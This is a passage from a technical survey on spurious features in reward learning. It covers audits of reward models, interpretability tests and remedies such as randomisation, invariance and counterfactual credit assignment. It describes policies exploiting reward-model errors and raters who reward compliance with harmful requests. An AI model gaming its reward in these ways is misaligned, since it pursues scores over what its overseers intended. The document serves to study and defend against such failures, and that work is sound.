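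Their solution is to rewrite twice, as Bharadwaj and colleagues later did, so that side effects such as corrected typos appear in both versions. For a response $y$ that has the feature, the first rewrite removes it and the second puts it back. The audit then ignores the original and compares the two rewrites:

$$\delta = R\big(x, \mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)\big) - R\big(x, \mathrm{Re}(y,0)\big)$$

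Here $R$ is the reward model's score and $\mathrm{Re}(y,w)$ rewrites $y$ so that the feature is present ($w=1$) or absent ($w=0$). For a response without the feature, the rewrites occur in reverse order.

To check the double-rewrite method, Reber and colleagues used it to measure whether beginning with a vowel affected a film review's score, which it should not. They added typos to the reviews that began with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6. Rewriting it to begin with a consonant also fixed the spelling and raised the score to −5.6. A second rewrite restored the initial vowel and left the score at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would therefore suggest that the vowel lowered the score by 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites shows no effect. With more typos, the error grew for both the simple comparison and the single rewrite but stayed close to zero for the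 double rewrite.

The proof that the errors cancel assumes that the side effects do not depend on whether the rewrite adds or removes the feature, and that they add to the score separately from the feature. Length may well violate the first assumption, because a model that shortens an answer can delete facts that it cannot restore when it lengthens the answer again.

One of Reber and colleagues' main results is that double rewriting gave much smaller effects of length than the simple comparison did on several leading reward models. They suggest that length bias may be mostly an artefact of naive evaluation. But if the rewriting model lengthens answers with filler, they measured the effect of padding. The result would then suggest that padding raises the reward models' scores less than the raw correlation implies, but it would not show how the models score length that comes from extra information.

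Double rewriting costs about $60 for 25,000 film reviews, which is cheap enough for routine use. It can also reveal problems with corrected reward models. The developers of one model had tried to remove length bias and several other faults from an earlier one, but the new model had improved less on length than the simple comparison suggested, and it may have started to penalise complexity. Reber and colleagues acknowledge, though, that auditing a reward model does not show how strongly a feature will affect a policy trained on it.

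### Counting features during training

Developers can also track how a habit develops by saving rollouts at regular intervals and counting how often a feature appears. They need separate counts for prompts where the reward applies and prompts where it does not. Mentions of goblins rose in both groups, so OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread beyond the prompts where the reward applied.

Detecting rare features requires very large samples. By the formula for separate groups, detecting a rise from 4 to 11 mentions per 100 responses takes about 220 responses at each point in training, while detecting a rise from 4 to 11 per 100,000 takes about 240,000. A check of a few thousand outputs could therefore miss a habit that millions of users would eventually notice.

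Counts can also rise for reasons unrelated to the feature. If training makes responses twice as long, almost every word will appear in more of them, so developers should also compare rates per thousand words. If they track 1,000 words whose underlying rates have not changed, a test at the 5% level will flag about 50 of them by chance. Checking the flagged words on fresh rollouts removes most of these false alarms.

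Even a real increase in a feature during training does not show that the reward favoured it, since Qwen wrote code more often when trained with random rewards. A parallel run without the suspected reward gives much better evidence than tracking the same run for longer.

### Saliency maps

A *saliency map* highlights the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. One common method blurs a small patch of the screen, measures how much the scores for the possible actions change, and repeats this across the image. A blurred patch usually matches nothing that could happen in the game, so the network's reaction to it may reveal little about how the network uses the object underneath.

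Researchers have often drawn conclusions from saliency maps that the maps can't support. Atrey and colleagues found 46 claims about game-playing agents in 11 papers that used these maps as evidence. Forty of the claims explained what an agent had learned, but only three came with further experimental evidence.

To test such explanations, Atrey and colleagues used versions of Atari games that let researchers edit the state directly. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. A popular explanation holds that agents learn to open a tunnel through the wall and aim for it, and the saliency map highlighted the tunnel. But when the researchers moved the whole wall sideways, the highlighting weakened for shifts in one direction and strengthened for shifts in the other. It also changed when they moved the ball and paddle to match. An agent that had learned to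 aim at tunnels in general should have responded to the tunnel in any position.

In Amidar, where the player covers a maze while avoiding enemies, saliency maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's own figure. The game always responds to the same moves in the same way, so the agent might have been using the score to look up its next move, much as a Sonic agent could use the timer. Atrey and colleagues reset the displayed score, randomised it, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. These changes reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, yet the saliency of the score followed almost the same course each time. The correlation between the change in saliency and the change in reward was only 0.04 to 0.27. The maps correctly showed that the score affected the agent, but not what the agent used it for.

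The researchers also thought that nearby enemies looked more salient than distant ones. Measurements over 1,000 frames showed no consistent relationship between distance and salience, and moving the enemies barely changed their salience. These results support the paper's advice to treat a saliency map as a source of hypotheses, but the tests involved one type of agent in two games, so they do not show how often such maps mislead.

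Maps are easier to interpret when each input is a named quantity. For the robot arm that learned to spin, Tien and colleagues could see from such a map that the learned reward increased with joint speed.

### Probes and activation patching

A *probe* is a simple classifier that predicts a feature from a network's internal activations. Researchers train it on examples with and without the feature, then measure its accuracy. High accuracy shows that the activations contain information about the feature, but the network may not use that information. The probe can also learn a spurious feature. For example, a probe meant to detect confidence may detect shortness instead if all the confident answers in its training examples are short.

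Researchers can test whether a network uses the information in its activations by changing them. When Fein and colleagues removed the direction associated with length from a reward model's activations, its scores became much less correlated with length. Three of their five reward models shared a training pipeline but had different base models, so a bias that varies among those three probably depends on the base model.

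*Activation patching* is a more precise form of this test. It needs a counterfactual pair, such as an answer with bold text and the same answer without it. The researcher runs the network on both and stores its activations. The researcher then runs it on the bold version again, but replaces the activations of one layer or component with those from the plain version. Suppose a reward model gives the bold answer 4.0 and the plain answer 3.0. If patching one layer lowers the bold answer's score to 3.2, that layer carries information responsible for 80% of the difference:

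$$\frac{4.0 - 3.2}{4.0 - 3.0} = 0.8$$

Zhu and colleagues used a version of this method in the thinking-mode experiment, where it removed 75% of the gain from training. Their comparison with random directions is an important control, because almost any large disturbance can make a network perform worse.

Patching can mislead because combining activations from two runs can create an internal state that no real input would produce. A component may also appear unimportant because another compensates when it is patched. Patching shows where a feature's effect passes through the network, not whether the feature is spurious. For example, bold text and factual accuracy could both affect the score through the same layers.

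A simpler intervention suppresses individual neurons. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* finds neurons whose activity correlates strongly with a known feature, such as length, and suppresses their signals when the reward model scores a response. This tests whether the neurons affect the score, which correlation alone doesn't show. Changing fewer than 2% of neurons made the reward models less sensitive to several spurious features without lowering their benchmark performance. Most of the neurons that carried these signals were in early layers.

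The researchers also used the treated reward models, which had 2 billion and 7 billion parameters, to label preferences for training language models. The results on AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, two tests of chatbot responses, were comparable to those from a leading 70-billion-parameter reward model. But both tests normally use a language model as the judge, so the earlier caution about such judges applies.

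### Sparse autoencoders on preference data

Probes and patching require a named feature, but a *sparse autoencoder* can suggest features to test. It is a small network that learns a list of items and tries to reconstruct each vector from only a few of them. Because it can use only a few at a time, the items often correspond to something a person can recognise.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, applied this method to seven collections of human preferences. They converted both responses in each pair into *embeddings*, vectors that summarise meaning, and subtracted one from the other. A separate autoencoder for each collection learned 32 features of these differences, of which about four were active for a typical pair. For each feature, a language model read five pairs in which the feature was strongly active and wrote a description. A second model used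 only this description to label 300 other pairs, and the researchers kept the feature if the labels matched its activity better than chance.

Finally, they estimated how each feature related to the raters' choices, controlling for the difference in word count. The table shows some of the results as percentage-point changes in the predicted win rate.

| Collection | Feature of the response | Change in win rate |
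|---|---|---|
| LMArena (votes by chatbot users) | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists or bold text | +19 |
| HH-RLHF (ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness) | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Gives definite opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

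When Movva and colleagues read the examples behind the sustainability result, the topic was usually irrelevant to the question. Hostility to environmental concerns is unlikely to explain the raters' choices, since three-quarters of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A reward model trained on these choices could still learn to penalise sustainability when a user asks about it, which the raters never meant.

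The features captured much of what makes preferences predictable. They predicted raters' choices with an average score of 0.672, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.766 for a reward model with 3 billion parameters. In a sample of 5,000 choices that raters had explained, at least one active feature matched the explanation 60.4% of the time, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features.

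Movva and colleagues point out that these results are correlations, although a reward model can learn a feature whether or not it caused the raters' choices. The method also misses anything the embeddings do not represent. Embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is correct, so the researchers excluded maths, coding and other questions with objective answers.

The researchers also tested the refusal feature by changing the data. In LMArena, the feature was strongest in pairs where one response declined a harmful request and the other complied, and users usually preferred the one that complied. The researchers reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where the feature was strongest and trained a new reward model. Accuracy on the safety questions in the benchmark RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%. Accuracy on other subjects did not change significantly.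 This is good evidence that those comparisons had made the original reward model unsafe, but it does not show whether the model had learned to penalize refusals or to reward harmful content, because the pairs contained both.

Other researchers have put autoencoders inside the reward model itself, which is closer to testing what the model relies on. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* looks for the features that most raise or lower the score of a 7-billion-parameter model. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds the autoencoder into the reward model and has GPT-4o describe the text that activates each feature. One feature responded to calculations and programming, and another to privacy and ethical concerns. That paper classes a feature as positive or negative by its correlation with human preferences. To show that the score depends on a feature,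 a researcher would still have to change the feature's value and rescore the response.

### Tracing behaviour to training examples

Another approach is to find the training examples that produced a behaviour. The most direct test is to retrain without an example. Verhoeven and colleagues did this with 25 copies of a reward model, which would take a great deal of compute for a large one. Finding influential examples doesn't show what they have in common, so they also labelled each response for 84 features, such as emotion, politeness and agreement with the user. Together with information about the raters and the conversations, these features accounted for 52% of the variation in how well the models predicted unseen pairs in PRISM, and 38% in COMMUNITY.

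*Influence functions* estimate, without retraining, how leaving out a training example would affect a behaviour. They compare the change in the weights that the example encourages with the change that would make the behaviour more likely, adjusting for how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to robots trained to imitate human demonstrations. The experiment shows how to trace a spurious habit, but it does not show reinforcement learning creating one, because the robots received no reward during training.

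The method first runs the trained robot $m$ times and gives each run $\tau$ a result $R(\tau)$ of +1 for success or −1 for failure. It then estimates the influence of each demonstration $\xi$ on those results:

$$\hat{\Psi}(\xi) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{\tau}\frac{R(\tau)}{H}\sum_{(s',a')\in\tau}\;\sum_{(s,a)\in\xi} I\big((s',a'),(s,a)\big)$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps in a run, and $I$ estimates how much more likely the robot would be to take action $a'$ in situation $s'$ if training gave more weight to the demonstrated action $a$ in situation $s$. A demonstration gets a low score if it encouraged the actions the robot took in failed runs. Retraining without the lowest-scoring demonstrations should improve the robot's performance.

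In their bookshelf task, a robot arm had to take a book from a shelf. If another book lay on top of it, the robot had to pull the book out vertically; otherwise it could pull horizontally. The demonstrations contained equal numbers of both movements, but horizontal pulls occurred more often in front of a white background, and vertical pulls in front of another colour. When tested with the white background, the robot often pulled horizontally even when a book lay on top, which made that book fall. It succeeded in only 44% of attempts.

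The method used 25 test runs to identify horizontal pulls in front of the white background as the harmful demonstrations. Removing many of them made the data more balanced, and a robot trained on what remained succeeded 84% of the time. Each success rate comes from 25 attempts, so the improvement is unlikely to be luck, but its true size could be between about 16 and 64 percentage points. Changing only the background's colour would have shown directly whether the new robot still relied on it, but the background stayed white throughout the test.

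Two other methods for choosing demonstrations failed here. One trained classifiers to distinguish successful runs from failed ones, and it seems to have attributed the failures to the stacked book, which was present when the robot failed, but the robot's response to the background caused them. The other favoured consistent demonstrations, so it kept the horizontal pulls, which varied less.

The influence estimate weights every action in a run by the final result, as REINFORCE does, so scores from a small number of runs are noisy. In simulated tasks, the ranking of demonstrations settled after 25 to 50 runs on two tasks and 50 to 100 on a harder one. Scoring a full dataset takes about as much computation as training the policy. The method also ranks demonstrations one at a time, so it can miss redundant examples that may have little effect separately but a large effect together. Agia and colleagues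 knew about the white background because they had introduced it, and they leave the task of describing what influential demonstrations have in common to future work.

### Features nobody thought to test

Developers will not vary a feature such as background colour unless they suspect that it matters, but some warning signs can be found without suspecting a particular feature. If several policies trained separately on the same task earn the same reward in training but behave differently in a new situation, the training reward probably did not determine which rule to learn. If a reward model's scores keep rising while independent ratings fall, the policy is exploiting an error in the reward model. Neither sign identifies the feature, and the first will not appear if all the policies learn the same shortcut.

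Automated searches try to find candidate features to test. *UNMASK* (2026) looks for properties of text that predict its label, including particular words, length thresholds and the number of list items. It analyzed the six parts of RewardBench 2 but did not test a reward model, so the results describe the benchmark, not what any reward model has learned.

In the Focus part, nine of the ten strongest cues were features other than particular words, mostly length and formatting, and they marked the rejected responses. In the Safety part, the odds of a particular label were 161 times as high when an apologetic refusal was present. Length doubled the odds even in the Ties part, which was designed to favour neither label. A reward model could therefore score well on parts of the benchmark by using surface cues. This may partly explain why safety accuracy rose after Movva and colleagues reversed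 the labels, if their new reward model had simply learned to favour apologetic refusals.

*RewardExplainer* (2026) trains a language model to explain why a reward model scored one response higher than another, then checks each explanation by editing the responses in both directions and scoring them again with the reward model. Explanations that predict the changes in score become preferred examples for further training of the explainer. The method then uses the biases it finds to create new training data for the reward model. Checking explanations this way provides better evidence than a correlation, although the edits can introduce the same artefacts as in any other reward audit.

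Many of the cues found by these searches so far, such as length, formatting and refusals, were already known. Finding them again shows that a method works on known biases, but the same method could still miss an unfamiliar one. In a harder test, one group would plant an unusual cue in the training data and another would search for it without knowing what it was.

A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret. *UNMASK* tested 95 candidate cues in the Precise IF subset of RewardBench 2, where the better response follows an exact instruction, and found none significant. There may have been nothing to find, since each prompt gives a different instruction and no single surface property should mark the better response. But the search could also have missed a cue that its list of properties could not express, such as one that matters only for a particular kind of prompt.

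## Limiting leakage through data, representations and counterfactual credit

A developer who suspects that training strengthens a spurious feature can change the data, restrict what the policy sees or represents, or change the rule that turns rewards into updates. Each remedy requires information beyond the reward itself, and they differ mainly in which information they need.

### Randomising the feature

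The simplest remedy for the red tile is to put the key on a tile of random colour, so that colour no longer predicts reward. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of levels made a large difference.

Under the delta rule, a small share of such rooms can be enough. Suppose the key and the red tile appear together in most rooms, but a share $\varepsilon$ of rooms contain only one of them, half with the key alone and half with the tile alone. Both weights first climb to about 0.5, as they did when the two always appeared together. The tile's weight then shrinks by a fraction $\alpha\varepsilon/2$ per room on average, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. With $\alpha = 0.1$, halving the tile's weight takes about 700 rooms if $\varepsilon$ is 2% and about 70 if it is 20%.

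Any share of exceptions above zero would eventually remove the weight here, because every exception produces an error. Exceptions that reduce reward by almost nothing, such as a needless search, have much less effect.

To randomise a feature, the developer must know which one to vary and be able to vary it without disturbing the task. This is easy for the colour of a simulated tile but hard for the length of an answer, which usually changes with its content. Filtering, which OpenAI used on its creature words, also requires knowing which feature to target. Randomising can also remove useful information. If keys tend to lie on red tiles in deployment too, an agent that ignores colour will take longer to find them.

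### Editing the scene instead of the robot

When a robot learns its reward from human corrections, the person correcting it can provide examples that distinguish between competing explanations of what they want. Suppose someone wants a robot arm to stay away from a laptop. They would usually take hold of the arm and move it. But Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) point out in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* that moving the arm also changes its posture, lengthens its path and takes it farther from anything beside the laptop. The robot cannot tell which of these changes the person wanted.

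In one proposed method, the person edits the scene instead of the robot's motion. The robot replays the same motion while the person moves objects until the motion becomes acceptable. Posture and path length stay the same, so they cannot explain the edit.

Either kind of correction produces a *trace*, a sequence of states that runs from bad to acceptable. A loss based on the Bradley-Terry model trains a network to give each state a cost between 0 and 1 that falls along each trace. In one test, a cup that the robot did not need to avoid stood next to the laptop. When the traces came from moving the robot, every network learned a high cost around the starting positions of both objects, because moving the arm away from one had also moved it away from the other. One network learned a cost close to the true one from traces in which only the laptop moved.

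That network, the relational model, received the arm's position relative to each object, along with the object's type and attributes, which the researchers had specified by hand. Moving the laptop changes the arm's position relative to the laptop but not relative to the cup, so these inputs make the distinction easy to learn. Two graph networks, which had to learn such relations, learned too wide a high-cost area. An older method, whose inputs described the scene less fully, could not connect the cost with the laptop. The edits therefore helped only when the network's inputs could express what the edits showed.

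The graph networks did better when the preference was instead to avoid the laptop only while carrying an open cup. The researchers added closed-cup traces that expressed no preference, and the networks' error for the closed cup fell close to zero.

An edit can still be ambiguous. Moving the laptop also changes its distance from the cup and from the edge of the table, so the edit identifies the object but not necessarily the relation that matters. But editing requires less knowledge than randomisation, because people need to know only their own preference, not what the network might learn in its place. It is unknown whether they would choose informative edits, since Ngui and colleagues made all the traces themselves and have not yet run a user study.

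### Asking a person which reward was meant

In an earlier approach, an algorithm generates the competing explanations and a person chooses between them. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) started with an agent trained on 100,000 levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. They then recorded the first 50 time steps of 50 levels with the coin in random places, without giving any reward. A proprietary algorithm called ACE compared these recordings with the training data and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the end of the level and one for getting the coin.

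The algorithm could present a typical high-scoring image for each candidate function, and a person would pick the function whose image showed the coin. The agent then trained for another 100,000 time steps in the new levels, using the chosen function's estimates as its reward. The researchers tested four policies on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins.

| Policy | Levels in which it got the coin |
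|---|---|
| Random mixture of moves and jumps to the right | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| Agent trained on the average of both candidates | 65.42% |
| Agent trained on the candidate that a person chose | 71.70% |

The standard agent reached the coin in 3.6 percentage points more levels than a policy of moving blindly to the right, and the agent with the chosen reward did so in 16.2 points more. The agent with the chosen reward still missed the coin in 28% of levels. Armstrong and colleagues give no result for an agent trained on the true reward in these levels, so it is unclear how many misses came from an inaccurate candidate reward and how many from poor play.

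The person did not have to know about the problem in advance, but the algorithm needed examples from new levels in which the coin was not at the end of the level. One choice was enough because the right goal was one of only two candidates. With many correlated features, the algorithm might never produce the right candidate, and choosing between wrong ones would not help. The developers also tested their own algorithm on a single, well-known failure, where they already knew what a good pair of candidates looked like.

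### Hiding inputs from the policy

A developer who already knows which inputs are spurious can withhold them from the policy. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* tests this on CartPole, a simulation in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright and can score up to 500. The usual inputs are the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and speed. The researchers added eight more, which correlated with the right action during training but were pure noise in the test. Standard PPO received all 12 inputs, while their method, CausalPPO, received only the original four.

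| Version | Standard PPO, training | Standard PPO, test | CausalPPO, training | CausalPPO, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pole | 416 | 15 | 500 | 500 |
| Long pole | 460 | 23 | 487 | 487 |
| Heavy pole | 490 | 14 | 346 | 347 |

CausalPPO's test scores match its training scores by construction, because it never receives the noise. The result confirms how badly standard PPO fails when the hints disappear, but it does not test whether CausalPPO can identify spurious inputs, since the researchers supplied a list of them.

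With the heavy pole, CausalPPO scored 144 points less than standard PPO in training, presumably because it had to balance the pole without hints. The paper's main measure is the share of the gap between training and test that the method removes. That share is 99.8% for this version, but it doesn't reflect the lower training score.

Masking also doesn't help when the agent misuses an input it needs. In the Frozen T-Maze, the agent relied on its location instead of the signal, but it still needed to know its location to reach a goal.

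### Keeping only what predicts reward

*Bisimulation* offers a way to discard irrelevant inputs without naming them. It treats two situations as equivalent if every action earns the same reward in both and leads to equivalent situations. The bisimulation metric measures how far two situations are from this ideal:

$$d(s,s') = \max_a\Big(|R(s,a)-R(s',a)| + \gamma\,W_d\big(P(\cdot\mid s,a),\,P(\cdot\mid s',a)\big)\Big)$$

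Here $R$ is the expected reward, $P$ gives the probabilities of the next situation, and $\gamma < 1$ sets the weight on the future. $W_d$ is the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of probabilities, which is the smallest average distance, measured by $d$, that probability must move to turn one set into the other. An *encoder* network then learns a representation in which the distances between situations match $d$. If clouds drift at random and never affect anything that earns reward, two screens that differ only in their clouds have a distance of zero, and the encoder can ignore the clouds.

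The red tile passes this test. Suppose the key and the tile are both in the north in half of the training rooms and both in the south in the other half. The distance between the two kinds of room is large because walking north earns a point in only one of them. An encoder can reproduce these distances perfectly by recording only the key's position or only the tile's. The metric determines which training rooms the encoder must separate, but not which feature it uses to do so.

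In a new room with the key in the north and the tile in the south, the tile-based encoder produces the same output as for a southern room. The distance between the new room and an ordinary northern room is zero, since colour affects neither reward nor movement, but the encoder places them far apart. The metric would have exposed this error if training had included such rooms. Bisimulation can therefore remove features that are irrelevant in the data, but it cannot separate features that are perfectly correlated in the data. Practical versions often compare situations under the agent's current policy instead of taking the maximum over all actions, which also makes them vulnerable to policy confounding.

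*Invariance* methods use differences between environments. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* gives the standard objective, which trains a representation $\phi$ together with a predictor $w$ that uses it:

$$\min_{\phi,w}\sum_e \mathcal{R}_e(w\circ\phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla_w\mathcal{R}_e(w\circ\phi)=0\ \text{ for every environment } e$$

$\mathcal{R}_e$ is the prediction error in environment $e$. The condition requires the same predictor to be the best possible one in every environment separately.

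Suppose stepping on a red tile earns a point 90% of the time in one building and 70% of the time in another. With equal data from each, ordinary training on colour alone gives a prediction of 0.8. For squared error, the gradient at 0.8 is −0.2 in the first building and +0.2 in the second. Because these sum to zero, ordinary training leaves the prediction at 0.8. But neither gradient is zero, so the prediction violates the condition. A predictor based on the key is right in both buildings, so it satisfies the condition.

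Someone has to divide the data into environments where colour's link with reward differs, though they don't have to name colour as the spurious feature. If red earned a point 90% of the time in both buildings, a prediction of 0.9 for red would hold in both and pass the test. A correlation that the agent's own policy creates can also pass, because it may appear wherever the agent follows that policy.

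### Training against shifted correlations

Robust reinforcement learning trains a policy to do well in the worst of a set of possible environments. These environments usually differ by small random disturbances, which do little to break a correlation. *Seeing is not Believing* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car trained where traffic is heavy by day and light at night. Slightly altering the brightness and the number of cars would never produce heavy traffic at night.

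They therefore vary the hidden cause behind the correlation, such as patterns of human activity. If $P^c$ is the distribution of this cause in training, and $\mathcal{U}^{\sigma}(P^c)$ contains all distributions within a distance $\sigma$ of it, the goal is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\inf_{P\in\,\mathcal{U}^{\sigma}(P^c)} V^{\pi,P}$$

where $V^{\pi,P}$ is the total reward that policy $\pi$ can expect under $P$. They prove that problems exist in which a policy trained against ordinary disturbances does far worse under this criterion. With $T$ steps and at most 1 point per step, the shortfall is at least $T/8$.

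Their algorithm, RSC-SAC, cannot observe the hidden cause, so it approximates a change in it by swapping variables between recorded situations. To alter variable $i$ of situation $s_t$, it searches a batch for the situation $s_k$ with the highest value of

$$\frac{(s_t^i-s_k^i)^2}{\lVert s_t^{\neg i}-s_k^{\neg i}\rVert^2}$$

and copies that situation's value of $i$. The symbol $\neg i$ stands for all the other variables. Suppose the current situation has a brightness of 0.9 and traffic of 0.8. A candidate with values of 0.1 and 0.7 scores 0.64/0.01 = 64, and one with values of 0.2 and 0.1 scores 0.49/0.49 = 1. The algorithm picks the first and copies its brightness, which produces heavy traffic in the dark.

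A learned model predicts the reward and the next state, and the agent trains on a mixture of real and altered data. Training penalizes the model for each link it uses between an input and a prediction, so it tends to drop unnecessary inputs.

Ding and colleagues built four driving tasks and four robot-arm tasks whose correlations changed between training and testing. The table compares RSC-SAC with ordinary SAC and DBC, a method based on bisimulation. A score of 1 equals SAC's score in the training environment.

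| Task | SAC, test | DBC, training | DBC, test | RSC-SAC, training | RSC-SAC, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Behavior | 0.13 | 0.78 | 0.16 | 1.06 | 1.02 |
| Crossing | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.96 | 1.04 |
| CarType | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.96 | 1.03 |
| Lift | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Stack | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 1.04 | 0.77 |
| Wipe | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
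| Door | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.61 |

DBC's drop from 0.78 to 0.16 in the Behavior task fits the argument that spurious predictors can survive bisimulation. Its low scores with the robot arm are weaker evidence, because it had barely learned those tasks. Training against random noise often lowered scores. In the Crossing task, the two versions of that method scored 0.47 and 0.60, while SAC with no protection scored 0.81.

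RSC-SAC did well when between 20% and 70% of the data was altered. At 1% it was no more robust than SAC, and above 80% it did badly everywhere. Penalising the number of inputs only partly explains its success. Adding such a penalty to ordinary SAC helped when one of the correlated variables was irrelevant to the task, but not when both mattered, as with the positions of a door and its handle.

The method can be used without knowing which variable is spurious, but its input must be a short list of meaningful variables. Swapping single pixels of a camera image would accomplish little, and Ding and colleagues tested only low-dimensional inputs. Swaps can also break genuine causal links, and Ding and colleagues acknowledge that this can reduce performance.

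The predicted rewards are another weak point because they come from a model trained on the original data. If brightness and traffic were perfectly correlated in that data, the model could not learn from it which of the two affects the reward. The penalty would favour keeping only one of them, possibly the wrong one.

### Crediting actions for what they change

Counterfactual credit rules change how much an action gains from a reward that follows it. Meulemans, Schug and colleagues (2023), in *Would I have gotten that reward?*, introduced Counterfactual Contribution Analysis, or COCOA, which compares the chance of a rewarding outcome after an action with the chance under the policy's usual mixture of actions. The *contribution coefficient* of action $a$ in situation $s$ to a later outcome $u'$ is

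$$w(s,a,u') = \frac{\sum_{k\ge1}p^{\pi}(U_{t+k}=u'\mid S_t=s,A_t=a)}{\sum_{k\ge1}p^{\pi}(U_{t+k}=u'\mid S_t=s)}-1 = \frac{p^{\pi}(a\mid s,u')}{\pi(a\mid s)}-1$$

A positive coefficient means the action makes the outcome more likely. The second form, which follows from Bayes' rule, is easier to estimate from experience. It compares how common the action is in episodes that reached the outcome with how common it is in general.

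Suppose an agent presses a lever in 90% of episodes, and a reward arrives a few steps later with probability 0.6 whatever the agent does. The coefficient for pressing the lever is 0.6/0.6 − 1 = 0, because the chance of reward is 0.6 both after a press and overall, even though a press is usually followed by reward. The second form also gives 0, because in every 100 episodes the agent presses the lever in 54 of the 60 that are rewarded, or 90%, which is its usual rate.

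If skipping the lever lowered the chance of reward to 0.2, the overall chance would be 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.56. The coefficient would then be 0.6/0.56 − 1 ≈ +0.07 for pressing the lever and 0.2/0.56 − 1 ≈ −0.64 for skipping it.

When the lever has no effect, subtracting the average return also gives it zero credit, but only on average. A rewarded episode has an advantage of 0.4 and an unrewarded one has −0.6, and these cancel over many episodes. With exact coefficients, COCOA gives the lever zero credit in every single episode. Its full update is

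$$\sum_{t\ge0}\Big[\nabla\log\pi(A_t\mid S_t)\,R_t+\sum_a\nabla\pi(a\mid S_t)\sum_{k\ge1}w(S_t,a,U_{t+k})\,R_{t+k}\Big]$$

The first term handles immediate rewards in the usual way. The second covers every possible action, including those the agent did not take, and weights each later reward by the action's contribution to it.

An earlier method, Hindsight Credit Assignment, measured how much an action contributed to reaching a particular state. Meulemans and colleagues show that this choice of outcome creates spurious contributions. In one of their tasks, an agent can pick up a key before collecting apples of varying value. It then needs the key to open a door and reach a treasure. Every state records whether the agent has the key, so picking it up "contributes" to every later state, including those with apples, and gets credit for apples the agent would have collected anyway. COCOA avoids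 this by measuring the contribution to the reward, or to learned features of the rewarding object.

When the key and door were separated by a distance of 100 and the coefficients were exact, COCOA solved the task almost immediately. Hindsight Credit Assignment performed barely better than REINFORCE, and neither learned to pick up the key consistently in the episodes available. COCOA also needed fewer episodes to learn than the other methods when neural networks estimated the coefficients.

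When the treasure was worth the same as one kind of apple, the version that identified outcomes by their reward value did noticeably worse, because it could not tell the two apart. The version with learned features kept working. But those features come from a network that predicts reward, so they could be spurious.

The developer does not need to know which actions matter, but the estimated coefficients have to be accurate, and the correct values change whenever the policy changes. All of these tests used small environments with few actions.

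### Replaying an episode with other actions

*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* estimates credit by simulating what would have happened if the agent had acted differently at certain steps. Let $Y$ be the return of the recorded episode and $Y_Z$ the return after replacing the actions at a set of steps $Z$ with choices from a baseline policy. The loss from the replacement is $f(Z) = Y - Y_Z$, averaged over simulations. The credit for step $t$ is its Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a joint payoff:

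$$\phi_t=\sum_{Z\not\ni t}\frac{|Z|!\,(T-|Z|-1)!}{T!}\,\big[f(Z\cup\{t\})-f(Z)\big]$$

Suppose an agent must pick up a key and then unlock a door to earn 1 point, and the baseline policy does neither. Replacing either action with the baseline's loses the point, and then replacing the other loses nothing more. The action replaced first therefore accounts for the whole loss, so averaging over the two orders gives each action a credit of 0.5.

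The method also tries to hold random outcomes fixed. The simulation reuses the recorded rewards and transitions as long as it matches the original episode, and draws new random outcomes once the situation or action differs. Under this rule, an action with no effect, such as pressing the lever, can still receive a little credit in individual episodes. If the reward is drawn at the moment of pressing, a simulation that skips the lever draws it again. With the agent's own policy as the baseline, 10% of simulations skip the lever, so a rewarded press gets an average credit of 1 − (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.6) = 0.04 and an unrewarded one gets −0.06. Over many episodes, these average to 0.6 × 0.04 − 0.4 × 0.06 = 0.

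In the SkillLuck benchmark, the first of 100 actions leads either to a branch where the last action determines the reward or to one where a coin toss does. Without added noise, several existing methods matched or beat the Shapley method. When noise with a standard deviation of 3 was added to every reward, the Shapley method had the highest success rate, while REINFORCE and PPO failed. The Shapley method needed at most a quarter as many episodes as the alternatives, but each of its episodes took twice as many simulated steps.

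The Combinatorial Lock is a chain in which the agent can continue to the end for a full reward or stop at any point for about half. All methods started with one successful episode in memory. By a length of 15, every existing method had failed, and only the Shapley method combined with a special replay buffer still worked. Neither was enough alone. The Shapley method used 16 extra simulations per episode here, and it had no advantage once these counted towards the total.

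Credit also depends on the baseline. In a small maze where a successful episode took 13 steps, every step received nearly equal credit when the baseline acted at random. When the baseline could find its way but ignored walls, the steps after the door received almost no credit, since the baseline would have taken them too. The developer therefore has to choose a suitable baseline and needs a simulator that can continue an episode from a changed action.

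### Right action, wrong cue

A policy can tie an action to the wrong feature even when the action is credited correctly. Suppose an agent stands at a fork with the key down one path. Let $k$ be +1 if the key is on the right and −1 if it is on the left, and let $c$ encode the position of the red tile in the same way. The agent goes right with probability $\sigma(w_k k + w_c c)$. In training, the tile always lies under the key, so $k = c$.

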